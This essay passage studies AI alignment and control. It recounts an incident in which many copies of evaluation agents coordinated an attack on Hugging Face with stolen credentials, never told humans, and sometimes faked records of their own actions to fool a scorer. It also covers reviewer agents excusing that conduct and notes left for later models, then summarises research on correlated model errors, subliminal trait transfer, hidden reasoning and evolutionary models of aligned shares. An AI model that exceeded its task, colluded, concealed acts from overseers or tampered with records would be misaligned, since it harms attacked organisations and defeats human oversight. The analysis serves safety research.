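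Others objected to part of the attack but carried on with the rest. One refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because of the "huge ethical risks", but kept using the stolen credentials. Another asked the group whether it could email a researcher to request access to some data, and complied when another agent vetoed the email as social engineering. The agents' scruples could therefore change what they did, but METR concluded that this happened only rarely.

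No agent alerted a human. METR searched all the records and found three to six agents that considered doing so. Some decided that reporting was not their task, and some thought they had no way to report but did not look for one. Others instead used the message board to raise their concerns with the same group they would have been reporting.

The silence of all 1,200 agents is bad news for any defence that relies on informers. If each had independently had even a 1 per cent chance of telling somebody, the chance that none would do so would have been about one in 170,000. Either each agent's chance was much lower than 1 per cent, or their silence had a common cause.

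The incident is less direct evidence against Drexler's proposal, because these agents had nearly the same weights, compatible aims and an open channel between them, the reverse of what he specifies. They also had no offer of a reward for informing and no easy way to do it. The incident shows what happens without his conditions more than it tests them. It also shows how easily those conditions can fail, since OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart.

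### How the defenders did

The human defenders were not very reliable either. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents in an earlier ExploitGym run. Staff traced it to the evaluation and an improvised message board, but advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found and restarted its tests on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

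Most of the attacking agents had stopped before Hugging Face shut out the rest. A large fraction of them, including all the agents that METR identified as the attack's main coordinators, went silent at about the same time early on 12 July. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them but could not find out what it was, so defenders cannot count on the same thing happening in another attack.

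Hugging Face wanted to use leading American models to analyse the attack, but their guardrails against helping with hacking got in the way. It turned instead to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that has different restrictions, as Axios reported. The formulas count refusals like those of the American models as doing nothing. The refusals had nothing to do with disloyalty, and the models were presumably behaving as their developers intended. But the defence lost several models at once, because their developers have similar restrictions.

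People disagree about how much GLM contributed. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote an essay on the incident, saw no evidence that open models had provided significant defence during the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive replied that they had helped close some of the back doors that the surviving agents were still using.

OpenAI argues that the guardrails in its products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. The agents were running without the cyber safeguards, system prompts and automatic review that customers' versions have. METR did not investigate that claim, but thought the cyber classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. If so, much of the reliability of today's AI comes from controls around the model, which the owner of the machines can remove.

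#### AIs that judge other AIs

METR had too many records to read, so it gave most of the reading to agents running Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR found that these agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were examining. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-looking description, and the reviewing agent's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second agent that METR had review the case suggested that the write-up had, if anything, made the behaviour sound too worrying, since the other agents on the board had approved the submission.

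METR found no specific case of a reviewing agent lying, but it was not confident that it would have noticed. A lenient reviewer can do as much damage as a disloyal one. If a model finds its own lineage's excuses persuasive, it shares a blind spot with the models it monitors from that lineage. METR's researchers caught the problem because they read some of the original records themselves.

#### Messages left for the next model

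Copies of one model can affect one another without all running at the same time. In the AISI runs, later agents picked up accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left. At OpenAI, agents found the abandoned message board after the attack on Hugging Face had ended and carried on. Between 13 and 19 July, they gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Patel reports that some of them ran on a newer, more capable model, apparently from the same base as Astra. METR's investigation stopped at 13 July, so this part rests mainly on OpenAI's account.

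If he is right, the failure passed from one model generation to the next through notes the first had left behind, without shared weights or training data. The earlier list of shared causes did not include this one. A developer that replaced a misaligned model with a better one would also have to remove anything the first had written that the second could read.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

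The incidents mostly show copies of one model failing together. A balance of power between companies depends more on how often models from different lineages fail together, and three studies from 2025 provide evidence on this.

Elliot Kim and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), compared the mistakes of more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a task of matching CVs to jobs. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. But the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

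Shashwat Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), finding that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable. Raw agreement is misleading because two good models agree on most questions simply by being right. If two models are each right 90 per cent of the time on questions with four options, and their errors are independent, they will agree about 81 per cent of the time. The paper therefore measures how much of the possible agreement above the level expected by chance two models achieve. If these two models agreed 90 per cent of the time, they would score about 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The full measure also uses the probabilities that each model assigns to its answers.

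Similarity between models also affected oversight in two tests. Models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after accounting for the judged models' ability. A stronger model trained on a weaker model's answers improved more when the two were less alike. A company that wants its monitors to catch what its main model misses has reason to choose monitors that differ from it, but the evidence suggests such differences are becoming rarer.

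Some of this similarity is probably harmless. Questions that many models get wrong may contain one especially tempting wrong answer, much as Knight and Leveson's students made mistakes with the same angles. A shared misconception about chemistry is also no evidence of a shared wish to deceive. The 60 per cent figure therefore can't be used as an estimate of $\rho$, the correlation between alignment failures. But it does make a $\rho$ of zero implausible, because models trained by independent companies have the same blind spots in the areas where these can be measured.

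#### Traits that pass through numbers

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it produce only sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that did not fit the format, then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, on the numbers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards.

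The researchers repeated the experiment with a teacher model that earlier training had made misaligned, and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output. The student model then gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions nearly 10 per cent of the time, against less than 1 per cent for comparison models.

The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. If a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, a small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any data, will generally move it closer to the teacher overall and cannot move it further away.

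A developer therefore cannot rely on inspecting the training data to stop a bad trait from spreading between models that share a base. The finding is somewhat reassuring about models from different companies, since it suggests that misalignment would not spread this way between them unless they shared a base, as they do when the companies adapt the same open-weight model.

### What clean results can prove

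Suppose a model behaves well in every one of $n$ independent trials. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians commonly take the largest $p$ for which that chance is still at least 5 per cent as an upper limit. For large $n$ the limit is close to

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. A model with 300 clean trials could still fail 1 per cent of the time, and 3,000 clean trials bring the limit down to 0.1 per cent.

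If the five models in AISI's July tests are treated as one, their 44 clean runs put an upper limit of about 7 per cent on the rate of misbehaviour, at 95 per cent confidence. If each model had about nine runs, the limit for any single model would be 28 per cent, which is higher than the rate at which Mythos 5 misbehaved. The five models may behave much better than Mythos 5, but there are too few runs to establish that.

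#### A thousand runs of one model

The rule requires independent trials, and runs of one model are independent in only a limited sense. They can show how often the model slips, but they are much weaker evidence of whether its weights contain a flaw that some rare situation would trigger in every copy.

Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a lineage has such a flaw, and the model then passes all 1,000 test runs. The more often a flawed model would fail such runs, the more this result lowers the 2 per cent.

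| How often a flawed lineage would misbehave in testing | Chance that the lineage is flawed after 1,000 clean runs |
|---|---|
| Once in 100 runs | Less than one in a million |
| Once in 1,000 runs | 0.7% |
| Once in 100,000 runs | 1.98% |
| Never | 2% |

A million more runs would rule out the third row but would not make the fourth any less likely. The fourth row includes planted loyalties and models that misbehave only when they have a real chance of getting away with it.

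There are too few lineages to measure how common flawed ones are. Even if testers could tell with certainty whether a lineage was flawed, they would need to test about 150 and find no flaws to show that fewer than 2 per cent are flawed. Five clean lineages would show only that fewer than 45 per cent are. Researchers can partly make up for the shortage by studying smaller models, or by deliberately training flawed ones to see whether their tests catch them, provided the planted flaws resemble those that arise by accident.

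#### When the model knows it is a test

A test is also less useful if the model recognises it and behaves differently as a result. The ExploitGym agents knew they would be scored and thought hard about what the scorer would look at. At least 20 per cent of the agents in METR's records expressed clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7 per cent faked small parts of it, in what appeared to be trials of the technique. METR found that the agents wanted to fool the automated scorer and rarely reasoned about hiding anything from people.

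A model's beliefs about whether it is being tested can bias results in either direction. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. But an agent that mistakes a real company for part of a fictional exercise may behave worse than it would if it knew the company was real, which is one reason AISI is cautious about its July results.

Reading a model's reasoning helps to tell these cases apart, as long as the reasoning is honest. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a model that was heavily penalised for misbehaviour visible in its reasoning learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from its tests of Astra, and wants ways to check alignment that go beyond reading the model's reasoning.

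#### No test includes a takeover

Tests don't give an agent anything like a chance at a takeover, even if it can't tell it is being tested. An AI that would join a takeover only under certain conditions would have had no occasion to do so in these evaluations. Its clean record would be accurate, but it wouldn't show what the AI would do if those conditions were met.

The Hugging Face incident comes closest to being an exception, because the agents' opportunity was real. Patel quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated it, as writing that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". He doubts that it will be the last warning, but thinks it may be the last one he can understand.

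Cotra's estimate seems high given the agents' aims, because they were after test scores and METR reports no attempt to gain lasting control over people. But it is easier to accept when judged by what a defence needs, since hundreds of copies recognised that an attack was out of bounds, most of those present joined it, and the people responsible learned of it from their own monitoring about a week late.

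## Whether the aligned share would last

Even a perfect measurement of the aligned share would be accurate only for the day it was made. The share falls whenever aligned capacity grows more slowly than the rest, even if no aligned system is defeated or changes sides. Suppose that 90 per cent of capacity is aligned, that the attack-defence ratio is 3, and that the ratio of aligned to other capacity falls 5 per cent with each new generation of models. Aligned capacity starts at nine times the rest and has to stay at three times or more. It drops below that after 22 generations, or five and a half years if a generation lasts three months.

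Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection works on anything that competes and varies, and that variants that look after their own interests usually outgrow those that help another species. In one of his examples, careful companies tell their AIs never to break the law, and less careful ones tell theirs not to get caught. The second group of AIs has more options, so it tends to do better, and other companies copy it. This can happen without anyone intending harm or the AIs wanting to spread. If he is right, building some AIs that care about people helps little, because less scrupulous AIs will displace them.

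The argument implies which way the aligned share would move, but not how fast or where it would stop. Lo and Zhao model both, and in their model the aligned share can settle above zero under selection.

### Alignment as insurance

Lo and Zhao measure the AI population in computing power. One "instance" is enough computing power to run one copy of a reference model, so a large model counts as several. In each cycle of training and deployment, which lasts three months to a year, an aligned instance spends a fraction $c$ of its resources on a service to people, such as public health work, while a self-directed instance spends everything on making more copies of itself. The aligned share is the fraction of a lineage's instances that provide such a service. It describes behaviour in ordinary times, so an instance that counts as aligned in this model could still join a takeover.

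AI lineages that spend resources on helping people seem bound to lose ground to those that don't. If the help makes people richer, they can support more AI, but that support reaches every lineage, including those that didn't help.

A technical breakdown can save the aligned instances. In each cycle, with probability $p$, something the whole lineage depends on fails, perhaps its weights or its power supply. Every instance stops at once, and people choose which ones to restore. If they prefer the instances that helped them, alignment is a disadvantage of $c$ in ordinary cycles but an advantage after a breakdown.

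Lo and Zhao call such a breakdown a correlated failure, but it is not a failure of alignment. In this model, alignment is worth paying for because of shared breakdowns.

Suppose that people always restore the right instances and that AIs cannot restore themselves. If a fraction $f$ of a lineage helps, the number that survive a breakdown is proportional to $f$, and growth in an ordinary cycle is proportional to $1 - cf$. Growth multiplies from one cycle to the next, so the lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth. Leaving out constants, that average is

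$$p \log f + (1-p)\log(1-cf)$$

which is highest at $f = p/c$, or at 1 if $p$ is larger than $c$. A lineage with no helpers grows fastest until the first breakdown wipes it out. A lineage made up entirely of helpers survives every breakdown but pays the premium on every instance.

If breakdowns come once in 50 cycles ($p = 0.02$) and helping costs a tenth of an instance's resources ($c = 0.10$), selection settles on an aligned share of 20 per cent. That is the most that restoration alone can sustain, and two things lower it:

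- People make mistakes. If they restore 95 per cent of the helpers and 5 per cent of the others, the share falls to about 15 per cent. When their accuracy drops to about 86 per cent, it reaches zero.
- AIs may learn to restore themselves. Once a lineage can do this about a fifth as well as people can, selection favours no alignment at all, however carefully people choose.

The calculation assumes that each instance decides separately, so a lineage can be mixed. Lo and Zhao also work out what happens if all the copies act alike, which is closer to how the agents in the Hugging Face attack behaved. The lineage then ends up either fully aligned or fully self-directed. If $p$ and $c$ stay the same and people choose perfectly, their formula gives full alignment only if the lineage's capacity to restore itself is below about 0.6 per cent of people's capacity to do so.

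#### Paying for help in ordinary times

People could also reward helpful instances between breakdowns, with money, hardware or data. If the extra reward at least makes up for what an instance loses by helping, selection favours full alignment. In the example, a bonus worth 10 per cent of an instance's ordinary earnings would be enough, if only helpers received it.

Much of the AI market may already work this way. Customers pay for useful systems, and developers spend the money on more computing power. But customers can reward only the help they see. A conditional joiner that does the same office work as a loyal system brings in the same income, so competition for customers could keep nearly every AI useful without making any of them more reliable in an attack.

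### How much alignment people need

The share that selection favours might not be enough for people. Lo and Zhao describe the growth rate of the human population as

$$\gamma_H + \Lambda\,[f\beta_+ - (1-f)\beta_-]$$

Here $\gamma_H$ is the rate at which the population would grow without AI, and $\Lambda$ is its exposure to AI, which rises with the number of instances per person. The benefit of aligned activity per unit of exposure is $\beta_+$, and the harm of self-directed activity is $\beta_-$. As AI becomes more abundant, exposure approaches a limit, $\Lambda_\infty$. Setting the growth rate to zero at that limit gives the required share:

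$$f_{\text{req}} = \frac{\beta_- - \gamma_H/\Lambda_\infty}{\beta_+ + \beta_-}$$

Suppose self-directed activity does three times as much harm as aligned activity does good ($\beta_- = 3$, $\beta_+ = 1$). If exposure has no limit, $\gamma_H/\Lambda_\infty$ is zero and the required aligned share is 75 per cent. If exposure levels off where $\gamma_H/\Lambda_\infty$ is 1, the population's growth offsets some of the harm, and 50 per cent is enough.

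With unlimited exposure, the formula has the same form as the threshold rule, $k/(1+k)$, except that $k$ is now harm divided by benefit. But the threshold rule concerns a fight with a rogue AI, while this formula concerns whether the human population grows or shrinks, so a world could pass one test and fail the other.

An aligned share of 20 per cent meets the requirement for unlimited exposure only if the harm is less than a quarter of the benefit. If the share is too small to meet the requirement, and AIs can outgrow people without human help, the human population in the model eventually shrinks towards zero.

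AIs are less dangerous if they depend on people to restore them. As the human population shrinks, people can restore fewer instances, so each breakdown reduces the AI population more. The harm then declines and the human population recovers. This protection would end once AIs could restore themselves.

### Guesses and luck

Nobody knows the values that go into these formulas, so Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations from ranges they chose for illustration. Breakdowns occurred in 0.1 to 5 per cent of cycles, helping used 2 to 50 per cent of an instance's resources, and the required share ranged from 10 to 90 per cent. Exposure was unlimited and AIs could not restore themselves. They then repeated this with more favourable ranges.

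| Assumptions | Draws in which selection favours enough alignment |
|---|---|
| Original ranges | 2.4% |
| Lower required share (2–20%) | 5.5% |
| People choose more accurately which instances to restore | 10.4% |
| More frequent breakdowns (1–10% of cycles) | 11.9% |
| Cheaper alignment (0.5–5% of resources) | 20.1% |
| All four changes together | 99.7% |
| Original ranges, with an ongoing reward of 0.05 | 10.7% |
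| Original ranges, with an ongoing reward of 0.20 | 36.4% |

Lo and Zhao warn that these percentages describe how much of an invented range of possibilities meets the condition, not how likely it is to be met. A different range gives a different percentage, as the jump from 2.4 to 99.7 per cent shows. The frequency of breakdowns is especially uncertain, because there is no record of failures that wipe out every instance that people don't restore.

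Comparing the rows is more useful than looking at any single figure. Ongoing rewards help a great deal even with everything else unchanged, and people can decide to offer them. But the optimistic rows all depend on the assumption that AIs cannot restore themselves. In the original ranges, giving AIs a tenth of people's capacity for restoration eliminates alignment in 95 per cent of the draws.

#### When chance decides

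In another simulation, Lo and Zhao let a larger human population restore more AI, which makes alignment more valuable to a lineage. They ran it 1,000 times with the same starting point and parameters, so only the timing of breakdowns differed. In 52 per cent of the runs, the aligned share rose above the required 32 per cent within ten human generations, and people prospered from then on.

The two runs described in detail show how this happens. One had five breakdowns in the first human generation, which held back the AI population while people became numerous enough for alignment to be advantageous. In the other, which had only one breakdown, AI multiplied before alignment had caught up, the human population began to decline, and the aligned share fell to zero.

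The result oddly implies that frequent outages are good for people, partly because the formula for human growth leaves out the harm outages cause. People would suffer if the systems running their hospitals and power grids kept failing. Ten human generations is also at least 250 years, a very long time to hold the parameters fixed.

### When people lose control of the copying

For now, people decide which systems to deploy, fund and copy, and they could use that power to hold back AIs that do not help. Lo and Zhao find that moderate penalties work better than harsh ones, because evaluators make mistakes. In their example, helping reduces an AI's growth by 10 per cent and pretending to help reduces it by 15 per cent. AIs that pretend always pass inspection, and evaluators misjudge one in ten of the rest.

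If the penalty for seeming self-directed is a 30 per cent cut in growth, honest helpers keep 87 per cent of maximum growth and fakers keep 85 per cent, so honest helpers grow faster. If the penalty is 90 per cent, occasional wrongful punishment reduces honest helpers to 82 per cent, and fakers grow faster. Honest helpers have the advantage only when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. Strict penalties could therefore produce a population that passes almost every inspection but is mostly self-directed.

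How fast alignment fades once controls end depends on how people choose which AIs to restore. If they ignore how the AIs behaved, a fully aligned type with a 5 per cent disadvantage per cycle shrinks to about 8 per cent of its former size relative to a self-directed type over 50 cycles, or one human generation. If people still choose carefully, the decline can be hard to notice. In three simulated cases, the average aligned share stayed at 87 per cent or more throughout the first human generation, but it was falling towards long-run shares of 48, 38 and 20 per cent. In the third case, the long-run share is below the required one third. The aligned share typically took between 600 and 2,200 cycles to get close to its long-run level.

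Putting this problem centuries away assumes that selection works only by some types outgrowing others. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares this kind of evolution with two faster ones. In the first, AIs pass on what they have learned. In the second, they also generate variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. The second adapts fastest, so AIs that redesign themselves could reach the final share much sooner.

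People also have to keep checking which AIs are helpful. Everyone benefits from the alignment this encourages, including people who don't check. Lo and Zhao treat this as selection among human types and find that those who check die out if the benefits are fully shared. Taken literally, that would require many generations, and they acknowledge that institutions could change the result. But free-riding can happen much faster in business. For example, a cloud company that restores a customer's servers after an outage has little reason to investigate how the customer's AI has been treating the public.

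### Aligned systems that police one another

In Lo and Zhao's model, people have to reward the helpful AIs. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) asks whether AIs could do the policing themselves after people have lost control. This is closer to a balance of power, though his AIs use trade rather than force.

In Chassang's model, AIs run farms. Half grow barley and half grow hops, so they have to trade to make beer. Each AI then decides how much beer to send to people and how much to spend on acquiring more farms. Generous farms expand more slowly, so selfish ones take over unless something stops them. Chassang proposes a strict norm under which farms share with people and refuse to trade with any farm that breaks the norm, whether by not sharing or by trading with violators.

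Suppose that the farms that follow the norm, the enforcers, send a fraction $s$ of their beer to people, and that a fraction $a$ of all farms are enforcers. An enforcer finds a willing partner with probability $a$ and keeps $1-s$ of its beer. A selfish farm can trade only with other selfish farms, which it meets with probability $1-a$, but it keeps everything. The enforcers therefore grow faster when $(1-s)a > 1-a$, or

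$$a > \frac{1}{2-s}$$

If enforcers give away half their beer, they must make up more than two-thirds of the farms for the selfish farms to die out. Below that share, the enforcers starve because they refuse most of the partners they meet.

A population that starts with only enforcers would therefore resist a few selfish newcomers. But more keep appearing, and by chance they will sometimes exceed the one-third share they need to take over. It is harder for enforcers to regain control, because they need a two-thirds share when starting from nothing. If ten farms give away half their beer and changes of type are very rare, Chassang's formula implies that in the long run they spend only about 0.2 per cent of the time as enforcers.

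He proposes "pragmatic" enforcers, which share and refuse trade when they are a large majority and act like selfish farms when they are not. Under certain conditions, such a population is fully pragmatic and shares with people at least half the time. But these enforcers resemble conditional joiners, since both are loyal only while the loyal side is winning. The design might preserve alignment over many generations and still be a poor defence in a crisis, when the aligned side most needs its members to stay loyal.

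#### What happened on the simulated farms

Chassang also had an OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, run 100 farms for 100 rounds, repeating this ten times for each starting set of principles. Each farm followed a short constitution, which its trading partners could read and which it revised after every round.

| Starting principles | Share of beer that went to people | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|
| Share with people | 13.9% | 99% |
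| Share, and refuse to trade with farms that don't | 21.6% | 92% |
| Share, and trade only with farms that enforce the same norm | 26.7% | 76% |
| Pragmatic version of that norm | 33.0% | 77% |

Policing helped, but farms with the strict norm turned down so many trades that they produced much less beer, and people received hardly any more from them than from farms with the simpler rule. The pragmatic farms sent people about a quarter more beer than either of the others.

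Sharing declined over time under all four sets of principles. Farms softened their promises, attached conditions to them or let notes about which seeds grew best crowd them out, but they seldom became openly selfish. Chassang deliberately sped this up by replacing 40 farms and partly rewriting about a quarter of the constitutions each round, so the simulation gives little evidence of how long such drift would take in reality.

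His scheme requires AIs to know one another's principles, but a company may keep its models' instructions secret, and a published constitution does not guarantee that a model follows it. The scheme also requires many independent producers, because a firm that grows its own barley and hops has no partners who could refuse to trade. He argues that this is possible even with only a few model providers if the agents built on their models remain separate, but agents that share a model may also share any drift in that model.

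### What the selectors reward

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models AIs that design their own successors while people control the computing power and give more of it to the designs they judge best. He shows that if fooling the judges adds to an AI's success on top of its real ability, evolution will favour both ability and deception. He suggests allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement.

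Harris's objective criteria would remove the reward for flattering an evaluator, but they could create a different problem. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AIs that learn from experience when to finish a task and when to follow a rule of conduct that conflicts with it. In the model, AIs that people reward for good conduct learn to behave well, but later training that rewards only finished tasks gradually undoes this. The more experience of human judgement an AI has had, the more task-only training it takes to undo its good conduct, provided it remembers that experience. Even then, it can break rules well before its general disposition changes. Harris's criteria would avoid this problem only if they measured conduct as well as results.

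Other papers disagree about whether mutual benefit can sustain the relationship between people and AIs. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) is fairly hopeful. In its model, more reciprocity widens the range of conditions in which both do well, while too little governance permits domination or collapse and too much holds back development. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* distinguishes relationships based only on mutually beneficial exchange from those that depend on the AI caring about people, and argues that the first kind will not last once AI is far more capable.

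Lo and Zhao's insurance is an exchange of the first kind, because their AIs help people in return for repairs. An AI that cared about people might go on helping after it could repair itself, but helping would still use resources, so a competitor that didn't care would grow faster.
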